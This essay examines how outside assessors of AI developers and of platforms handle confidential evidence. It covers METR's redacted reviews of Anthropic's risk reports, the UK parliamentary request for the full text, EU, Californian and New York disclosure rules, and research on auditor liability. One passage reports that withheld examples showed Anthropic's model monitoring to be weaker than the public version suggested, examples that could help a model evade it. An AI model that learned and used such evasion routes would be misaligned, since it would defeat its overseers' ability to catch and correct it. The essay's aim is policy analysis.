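METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

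Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. By Brinsa's account, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

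The public benchmark figures alone support an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, which could mean almost no change or nearly a tripling. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly any narrower. The withheld evidence may have made the team more confident that the acceleration was real, but it does not seem to have narrowed their estimate of its size much. METR also cautions that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers are therefore probably missing the chance to disagree with METR about how to weigh ambiguous facts, which is where an assessor is most likely to go wrong, rather than any single decisive fact.

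Readers of the public version have even less basis for judging the 80% figure, because it is a subjective estimate and Anthropic removed some of the evidence that METR used to choose between explanations.

People who repeated the main estimate left out some of its limits. Scripps News (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, says Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR said only that such figures would not surprise it. An author whose readers cannot check the evidence should put the main limits in the same sentence as the number, because most people may see only that sentence.

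### The UK Parliament's request for the full text

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redactions removed confidential information that was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

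Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, Anthropic still had time to respond.

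Byrne is right that White's reason does not fully answer the second request, because it explains why a rival should not read the evidence, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. A committee has several members and staff, and parliamentary privilege would protect an MP who disclosed the contents in a debate, so Anthropic could not sue the MP. White's letter does not mention this concern.

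There are ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic could let a few members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies, or METR could brief the committee in private if Anthropic released it from its duty of confidentiality. Another possibility is to bring in a second expert reader. White mentions Anthropic's work with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute could read the full text and tell the committee whether METR's public version is a fair account of it. The MPs would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one assessor's view of what it meant. (Byrne's letter is a request and does not cite any legal power to obtain the report. Some regulators have such powers over developers.)

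### Private and public versions of Anthropic's Risk Report

Outside readers usually cannot tell how much a redaction has changed a document's meaning. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report are unusual because METR read the private version and could publish some of the differences between it and the public one.

One difference between the public and private versions concerns the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that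 one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt, which mattered because two is also the number in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI also has to be a plausible cause. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was still short of that threshold, while readers of the private version would have known that it might already have crossed it. METR concluded the same about the company's early warning threshold.

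By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. It is encouraging that the public version left enough for someone else to reason with. But the conclusion is less secure than it looks, because METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

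It is hard to see how a competitor could have used the missing doubt. Whether Anthropic redacted it or chose different words for the public, it would not help anyone speed up research. Three months later, Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two.

The other difference is about monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would conclude.

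Publishing that finding was the right way to handle the gap. METR let readers know which way to adjust their opinion without revealing the examples, some of which might help a person or a model avoid the monitoring. Larkspur's assessor would be doing the same thing with the fraud monitoring.

The review's statement about redactions could still confuse a hurried reader. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had made no redactions, and that METR had made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Both points are about METR's review, but Anthropic had separately redacted the report that METR was reviewing. An assessor in this position should write one sentence on what the developer removed from the review and another on what it removed from the underlying document.

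An assessor needs both the public and unredacted versions of a report to compare them properly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that the public version lacked. Counting redacted passages is useful but can understate what is missing, because a developer may keep other evidence in a separate document that it never meant to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the contents of one such supplement, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of accelerating research. The assessor should therefore describe any evidence it relied on that the public cannot read, whether or not the developer redacted it from the report.

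### Publishing the evidence or only the conclusion

In a post about outside risk assessments, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor uses a developer's private information to answer a question and passes on only the answer, as METR did in November. He does not mean the term as a criticism and will probably choose a different one in future.

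By his definition, a conclusion is laundering if it relies on facts that the report leaves out. An example is "Based on private facts, the monitoring is adequate", because the assessor has decided for readers what those facts mean. An assessor who writes "The monitoring caught 45 of 50 staged frauds" isn't laundering, because readers can decide for themselves what the result means, although they still have to believe that the assessor isn't lying. The November assessment contains some of each. METR published its benchmark estimates with several alternatives, but its overall judgement also depends on facts that Anthropic removed.

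Shlegeris classifies METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as evidence-laundering. He thinks METR's pilot with four developers involved only a little of this, because METR mainly withheld which company a fact was about. Assessors can also have their own secrets, and he counts tests for dangerous capabilities among them. An assessor that published every question in such a test would make it easy for developers to train models to pass it.

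He thinks the main strategic question is whether an assessor should launder evidence or publish it. Another of his distinctions helps answer it. When a developer won't show its evidence, an assessor can either assume the worst or make its best guess. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer whose evidence is worse than people expect does better by hiding it. If the assessor assumes the worst, people inside the company who know the truth can dismiss the result. His example is AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices. It scored Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

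An assessor who has seen the private evidence can tell readers whether it is favorable without disclosing it. METR had seen the monitoring examples that Anthropic withheld, so it could tell readers that they were unfavorable. This is the best argument for accepting confidential access even when the evidence will stay private, but it holds only if the assessor is willing to publish unfavorable findings.

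Cotra wants outside investigations to work like science, with "evidence transparency", meaning that assessors publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that an assessor was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. She expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help to set standards. Outsiders could also judge the assessors more easily, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

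She accepts that intellectual property and limited staff make complete transparency impossible. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. Nobody outside could say the same of the November assessment.

Developers object that a public document also informs their rivals. In a post that Brinsa relays, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details mattered to Anthropic's business and that rivals could use them to speed up. The concern about rivals is not only commercial, since Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down and helping rivals speed up would work against that.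 But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed, because both are reasons to remove the same passages.

Cotra's first benefit and McCandlish's worry are both about competitors learning from what an assessor publishes. Which matters more depends on what they would learn. A rival that reads how Anthropic's monitoring fails might improve its own monitoring, which would make everyone safer. But if it learned which changes doubled the pace of research, it would probably copy them. Anthropic therefore has a better case for the redactions in November than for withholding the monitoring examples, unless those examples would help someone evade the monitoring.

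Some evidence can't be cleanly separated into commercial secrets and safety information. An internal chart of research speed, for example, might reveal a training method and also show that the company is close to a safety threshold. The contract could set a date for releasing such evidence. Rivals tend to discover the same methods within a year or two, so by then the chart would be of little use to them, but other researchers could still check whether METR had read it correctly. Anthropic could offer the committee a release date now, even if it refuses to send the report by 11 December.

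## What AI laws send to regulators and what they publish

Anthropic could refuse a parliamentary committee's request for METR's full report because the request was not binding. A law can require a developer to show its evidence to a regulator and separately set how much of it everyone else may read.

| Regime | Who receives the fullest version | What the public gets | What the company may remove | Whether an outsider may rely on it |
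|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office | A summary, in some cases | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | The code gives no such right |
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission and a national regulator | The audit report, within three months | Confidential information, security weaknesses, and anything that could harm users or public security | Auditors' reports exclude it |
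| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports and some risk summaries | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety | Only the attorney general can enforce the law |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A new state office, for incident reports | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Only the attorney general can enforce the law |
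| US voluntary framework | The federal government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nobody, unless the city asks | The results of a yearly bias audit | Figures for very small groups | A job applicant may use it as evidence against the employer |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, the role that TÜV Rheinland had for breast implants. The notified body audits the developer's quality system and gives the developer a report, which nobody has to publish. Few such reports exist yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

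The Act does not require an outside audit of general-purpose models, even the most capable ones. Their developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. *AI Audits*, a policy memo from September 2025, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter writes a "Model Report" on the model's most serious risks and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include any available results from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, or explain why there are none. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and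 details that would weaken its safeguards.

The code does not override an evaluator's existing duties of confidentiality, so a badly drafted contract could keep the evaluator's report from the AI Office as well as the public. The contract should let either party give the AI Office the complete report, and should stop the developer from sending only the favourable parts.

Article 78 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with each other, issue warnings and meet their obligations under criminal law. An assessor can make a warning easier to issue by describing the danger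 and the testing method in separate passages. The AI Office could then repeat "the model gives useful help with attacks on hospital networks" without revealing the prompts that produced the help.

### Audits that everyone can read but few may use

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits check whether a platform follows the Act's rules, including those on the algorithms that recommend posts and products. The reports go to regulators and are also published online, so they are the best available evidence of how auditors write for a regulator when the public can read the report too.

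The EU's detailed rules for these audits, on EUR-Lex, call for reasonable assurance. Under Article 42, the platform sends the report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based, and publishes it within three months of receiving it. If the platform removes anything from the public version, it must give the regulators the complete text and its reasons for the removal. The auditor must keep the platform's information confidential even after the audit ends, but under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, that duty must not hinder transparency or enforcement.

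Auditors put restricted-use paragraphs in these public reports. In the audit that X (2025) published, the accounting firm BDO says its report is only for X, the Commission and the national regulator. BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X unless it agrees to in writing. Under that wording, the Commission may use the report but could not hold BDO responsible for a mistake in it.

Google (2025) published EY's audit of its app shop, Google Play. EY expressly excludes from reliance on the report any "users of the service" who can read it only because the law requires its publication. The report's pages carry both the words "Confidential" and "Non-Confidential Version". Deloitte placed a similar restriction on its audit of the online fashion shop Zalando, but says the restriction does not affect Zalando's duty to publish.

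These paragraphs probably protect the auditors from claims by most readers. Someone who lost money to a fraudulent app would struggle to show that EY wrote its report to guide them. Caparo's claim failed for a similar reason, because it had used an audit meant for shareholders to plan a takeover. The Act lets users seek compensation from the platform that broke the rules, but has no similar provision for claims against the auditor.

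The paragraphs do not prevent misunderstandings. Zalando fully met 71 obligations and partly met four, and another 19 never came up. Its overall result was still "negative", because under the EU's rules one negative finding is enough. X's overall result was also negative, because BDO gave no opinion on ten of its 75 obligations. The Commission was investigating X over those ten, and BDO could not get enough information about the Commission's reasons. BDO gave favourable conclusions on 51 of the others, and the remaining 14 never came up.

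Those ten covered X's assessment of the risks it creates, misleading design, its public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving the last three. The audit was therefore least useful on the obligations that most worried the regulator. Even without seeing the Commission's file, BDO could presumably have tested whether the archive worked, but it might then have publicly contradicted the regulator it was writing for.

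Publishing the details lets outsiders question an auditor's standards. For example, the Act requires platforms to let users contact them "rapidly". EY's report shows that Google defined "rapidly" by whether the steps required would hinder someone from sending a message, not by how soon anyone answers. EY gave Google a positive conclusion on that obligation. Readers who think the definition is too generous can object to it, but they would not have seen it if Google had published only the result.

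Publication also did not stop Deloitte from reporting awkward facts. It wrote that it could not rely on Zalando's internal controls working as intended, so it tested the results directly. In some cases it had no independent data to check that Zalando's records were complete.

The second round of audits covered 23 platforms and search engines, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026). KPMG (2026) found that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published a report by December 2025, although both were due to have their first audit that year. They may have sent reports to the regulators, but anyone can tell that two published reports are missing because the Commission names every platform that needs an audit.

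### California, New York and Washington

California and New York both considered requiring audits of leading AI developers but dropped the requirement, so neither state's law guarantees that an outside assessor will write a report. According to *AI Audits*, an early draft of California's SB 53 would have required an audit every year from 2030, but an amendment in September 2025 removed that provision. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act.

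Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

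Other information goes only to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The main effect on an assessor is that the developer has to describe the assessor's work in public. A developer could accurately say that "an independent laboratory tested the model" even if the laboratory spent two days on it and found serious problems. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the assessor has a good reason to ask to see the description before the developer publishes it. A customer misled by the description cannot sue under SB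 53 and would have to sue under another law.

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 kept the audit requirement. Under both, a developer would publish each yearly audit report within 90 days and justify any redactions. The state's attorney general could inspect the unredacted version, which would make a dishonest redaction risky. If Larkspur redacted its three weeks without an approval limit as a trade secret, as in the earlier example, an official could read the passage and see that it wasn't one.

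Under a voluntary federal framework, which President Trump called for in an executive order in June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about the framework. Until that changes, an assessor whose results a developer passes to the government cannot know who will read them, how long the government will keep them, or whether a competitor that advises the government could see them. The assessor's contract with the developer should specify which results may go to the government and on what conditions.

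### Publication alone in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use software to make, or substantially assist, hiring and promotion decisions. These employers must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year and post the results online. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out that employers do not have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

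The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing one group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

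Few employers posted audits or notices at first. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that it did not influence their decisions enough for the law to apply, a judgement the law largely leaves to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

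There are signs that some employers were hiding unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that level. More than one auditor had a client that paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

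An employer whose audit shows a bad result has a financial reason to break the law's publication rule. If the city discovers the violation, it can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would give the applicant's lawyer evidence.

The audits that did appear were often incomplete. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find by early November 2024 and showed that missing data on applicants' sex and race could hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose software passes 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men whose sex is recorded, a ratio of 0.9. If it also passed only 10 of another 50 women whose sex was not recorded, the true ratio would be 0.73. In *Auditing Work*, an auditor said the city's guidance left so much freedom over sampling that a dishonest auditor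 could easily pick records that "would give stellar results".

The city did not make up for these weaknesses. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The officials did not consult the city's technology office. They relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

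Local Law 144 is a harsh test of whether publishing audits works, because employers could decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. If a law had a clear list of the companies it covers, like the EU's list of platforms, it would be easier to notice which ones had published nothing. But finding the 17 problems in audits that were already online would still have required a reader with enough expertise and a reason to look.

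### How a report for a regulator gets out

An author should assume that people other than the regulator may read a confidential report. In the US, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but must release the rest of a document if it can reasonably separate the two. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The assessor or the developer should therefore get that assurance in writing before sending anything.

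Whether the public can see a document sent to a regulator depends on which regulator receives it. California's SB 53 requires incident reports and internal risk summaries, and exempts them from the state's public-records law. That exemption may not cover an assessor's full report that a developer volunteers. In the EU, anyone can ask the Commission for a document, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

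A court can still order disclosure of a report that is exempt from public-records requests. A retailer suing Larkspur could ask the court to order Larkspur or the assessor to hand over the report. The judge might limit access to the lawyers at first, but passages could become public at the trial or in the judgment. Anyone can now read in *Bily*, for example, that a senior auditor privately recommended warning Osborne's board about the company's weak controls.

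A report sent to a regulator can also leak, regardless of the rules on publication. Someone at the regulator could pass it to a journalist, or an attacker could steal it from the regulator's computers. Sending it to several authorities increases the risk.

Suppose Larkspur's assessor is writing to a regulator about the weakness in the order-notes box. A first draft might read:

> The payments team knew about the hole and left shops exposed.

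This would look terrible in a newspaper, and the assessor may not be able to prove it. A better version would be:

> Larkspur's payments team reported the weakness in October 2026. It was still present when we tested the agent between 9 and 20 November. We did not find out whether anyone had decided to delay the repair. Annex 2 contains the two messages that exploited the weakness. We ask the regulator not to release Annex 2, because fraudsters could copy the messages.

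The rewrite is just as critical of Larkspur, since it gives the dates and makes clear that the weakness remained. It replaces a guess about people's intentions with something the regulator can investigate. It also puts the dangerous material in one place with a specific reason for withholding it, which helps an official answer a public-records request. Stamping "confidential" on every page doesn't help the official in this way, and it may make the claim less convincing for the material that needs protection.

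The most dangerous details may not need to go into the regulator's files. The assessor could show Annex 2 to an inspector at Larkspur's office and record in the report that it did so. The regulator would then have no copy that anyone could request or steal. But the inspector could not study the messages later or show them to a specialist, so the assessor should keep a copy and agree to produce it if the regulator asks.

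The main text should be as self-explanatory as the version for Larkspur's retailers, because a journalist with a leaked copy who doesn't understand "suite R4" will probably guess what it means, whereas a regulator can call and ask.

### The case for a confidential channel

Developers' worry about competitors does not apply to a regulator. A regulator can use the exact wording of an attack to check whether other developers' models have the same weakness. It can also compare what companies tell it in private, which a single assessor may be unable to do. If three developers report that the same monitoring method failed, the regulator can warn a fourth without naming the three.

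A confidential channel also removes some of the incentive to withhold audits, which undermined Local Law 144. An employer that had to file its audit confidentially with the city would not have been giving evidence directly to applicants' lawyers. It would still have had to worry about action by the city, and perhaps about a court order, but it could not have stayed silent simply by not posting the audit on its website. Whether confidentiality makes reports more candid is a separate question, and banks and nuclear plants offer better evidence on it than AI does.

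Sending a report to a regulator achieves little if nobody there acts on it. New York City officials had access to 32 public audits but missed nearly all the problems that the Comptroller found. Reports on advanced AI models are much harder to judge than a table of impact ratios. An agency that cannot hire people with the right skills may file them without assessing them. Another may understand a report but ignore it because the government buys from the developer or wants it to succeed.

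Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Because the bias audits were public, Gerchick and her colleagues could examine them without anyone's permission and find faults that the city had not acted on. If employers had filed the audits in confidence, outsiders would have known only that the city had found one problem, and might have concluded that the software was fair. The Comptroller could still have found the faults, but only by using legal powers to inspect the city's records. The federal testing framework is an extreme case, since the public cannot tell whether officials are testing models thoroughly, or at all.

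A regulator can let outsiders check its work without publishing the secrets in the reports it receives. It could publish how many reports it received, how many its staff read within 30 days, and how often it demanded a change. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the safety incidents reported to it, which is a modest start. An independent inspector could also reread a random sample of the confidential reports each year, as the Comptroller did with the 32 audits, and publish how many problems the regulator missed.

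## Whether legal exposure makes authors franker or more guarded

When Lucas narrowed auditors' liability in California in 1992, he said he had seen no data showing that wider liability produced better audits. The ruling later gave researchers a way to collect such data.

An author who may have to pay for a missed problem could look harder and warn more readily, as New Jersey's judges expected in 1983. But one who expects a hostile lawyer to read every line could write as little as possible. Good evidence supports both predictions, though it comes from different kinds of legal exposure.

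### Warnings that a company may fail

Auditors who seriously doubt that a client can stay in business for the next year are supposed to say so in the audit report. This "going-concern" warning is a useful test of candour because clients do not want it and anyone can check later whether the company failed.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compares auditors' warnings about financially distressed companies in different US states. It classifies the states by how easily outsiders can sue an auditor for negligence and by how courts divide damages among defendants, which matters because an auditor who is partly to blame may have to pay a bankrupt client's share too. Auditors were more likely to warn about companies from high-liability states.

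States differ in many other ways, so the authors also examined what happened when California's 1992 ruling and New Jersey's 1995 statute sharply reduced auditors' liability. They measured the change in warnings in those two states and subtracted the change elsewhere. For example, if the share of distressed companies that received a warning fell from 40% to 32% in New Jersey and from 40% to 38% in states that kept their rules, they would attribute six of the eight percentage points to the statute. The authors found that warnings fell significantly in California and New Jersey relative to other states.

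The subtraction matters because Congress also made it harder to sue auditors in 1995. A study described in *Journal of Accountancy* found that, among companies that later went bankrupt, auditors were less likely to have given a warning after the federal act than before it. Lennox and Li (2012) note in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* that the act affected every US audit firm at once, so research on it lacks an unaffected group for comparison. The comparison between states largely avoids this problem, since the federal act applied in all of them.

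This evidence has limits. Investors file most of their lawsuits against auditors in federal courts, so state rules account for only part of an auditor's legal exposure. Both states reduced liability, and increasing it might not have an equal and opposite effect. The number of warnings also does not show how many were correct.

State liability rules seem to affect reported figures as well as warnings. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012) examines 3,107 observations of insurers' loss reserves, the money they set aside for claims, from 1993 to 2004. The sample includes only private insurers operating in a single state, so it is clearer which state's liability rules apply. The paper's premise is that auditors insist on more cautious reserves where outsiders can sue them more easily, and it presents its results as the first evidence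 that state liability standards affect auditors' behaviour.

### Warnings that protect the author

An auditor who warns more often may be examining companies more carefully, or may only want a defense against lawsuits. If a company fails after a warning, its investors will struggle to argue that the auditor misled them.

The protection a going concern warning gives auditors is hard to measure because shaky companies attract both warnings and lawsuits, which could make it look as if the warnings caused the lawsuits. Kaplan and Williams' *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?* dealt with this by estimating the effect of litigation risk on warnings together with the effect of warnings on lawsuits. Auditors gave more warnings when they faced a higher risk of litigation, and the warnings were associated with fewer lawsuits. Auditors have a large financial incentive to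 avoid being sued. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), legal costs are audit firms' second largest expense and can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

A warning that protects its author can still be correct, but extra warnings do not necessarily help readers. *There's No Place Like Home* reports that audit firms outside the four largest were up to 6% more likely to give a company its first going-concern warning if such warnings had been common in their state the year before. The extra warnings produced more false alarms without reducing the number of failures that auditors missed. A rise in warnings is therefore poor evidence of better audits. Because the cause was apparently local habit rather than the law, the finding does not prove that liability produces useless warnings.

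Suppose 100 of 1,000 distressed companies will fail within a year. Auditors warn about 200 of the 1,000, including 60 that fail, so a company that receives a warning has a 30% chance of failing. If auditors who fear being sued then warn about another 60 companies, all of which survive, that chance drops to 23%. The extra warnings reduce the auditors' legal risk but make each warning less informative to readers.

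Fox School of Business' *What happens when auditors are sued?* summarises evidence more favourable to liability. Barbara Su and her co-authors found that auditors at greater risk of litigation produce better audits and that their clients can borrow more easily. Easier borrowing is only partly evidence of better audits, because lenders may also value having a solvent auditor to sue if the borrower defaults.

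Audit quality can also improve when clients bear more of the legal risk. Under the "audit interference rule", an auditor sued by a client can blame the client's carelessness only if it interfered with the audit. Some US states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which increased clients' legal risk relative to their auditors'. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, a Fox School of Business paper by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, reports that clients then paid higher audit fees and had to correct their published accounts less often. The researchers think that clients with more to lose demanded better audits. A developer that could not pass the whole loss to its assessor might likewise pay for more testing.

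### Protecting the partners' houses

In a traditional British partnership, one partner's careless audit could cost all the others their savings and homes. From 2001, audit firms could become limited liability partnerships, in which only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk. If a traditional partnership holds $50 million and loses a lawsuit for $150 million, all the partners may have to pay the remaining $100 million from their own money.

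Lennox and Li explain that the change could raise or lower quality. Partners have less reason to check each other's work, but more reason to be careful with their own, because a careful partner no longer loses everything through someone else's mistake.

Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008 by 95 firms, 38 that switched and 57 that did not. After switching, firms were neither more nor less likely to issue a "modified" opinion, which contains a reservation or draws attention to a serious problem. Of 50 modified reports picked at random, 24 disclosed going-concern problems. Signs that clients were manipulating their profits, which could be tested on 60,968 of the audits, did not change either. Fees and the number of clients stayed about the same, so clients did not seem to mind the switch.

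The firms did take on riskier work. Their share of publicly traded clients, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by about 0.6 percentage points, a sizeable increase from the average of 1.6% before the switch. Lower exposure may therefore affect which jobs an author accepts even if it does not change the reports. This could be an advantage for AI, because someone has to assess the riskiest developers.

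The firms chose whether to switch, and a firm that expected its standards to slip might have been keener to do so. Lennox and Li reduced this problem by comparing each firm with its own earlier record. More importantly, the negligent partner and the firm's own assets remained fully exposed. The study therefore shows that protecting innocent colleagues did no visible harm, but not what would happen if the negligent partner were protected too.

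A Chinese study by Firth and colleagues, which Lennox and Li summarise, comes closer to testing that. It compared audits from 2000 to 2004 by traditional partnerships and by limited companies, which protect the personal wealth even of negligent auditors. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. Lennox and Li acknowledge that the difference may be due to the extra protection or to China's weaker institutions at the time.

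The two studies give some support to capping liability at an amount that would still hurt the assessor. Larkspur's assessor accepted up to $1.4 million of liability on a $200,000 fee, so a mistake could cost it seven times its fee. An assessor who made every reader sign a release letter, and whose contract excluded all liability to the developer, would be closer to the Chinese companies.

### Rating agencies that would not be quoted

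The main credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, responded to new liability by telling companies that they would not consent to having their ratings in offering documents. A US rule had exempted them from the section 11 liability that other experts accept when they agree to be named in those documents. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, removed the exemption on 21 July 2010.

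This immediately stopped companies from publicly selling bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, because securities rules required the offering document to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and companies could not do that without the rating agency's consent. The next day the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's lending company that it could leave the ratings out for six months. In November the staff extended that permission indefinitely.

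The agencies kept publishing the same ratings elsewhere, so investors could still find them. The new liability therefore removed the ratings from the document where a mistake would have been most expensive, but made no one answerable for them under section 11. Likewise, if an AI assessor refuses consent when a developer goes public, the developer's investors cannot sue the assessor under section 11.

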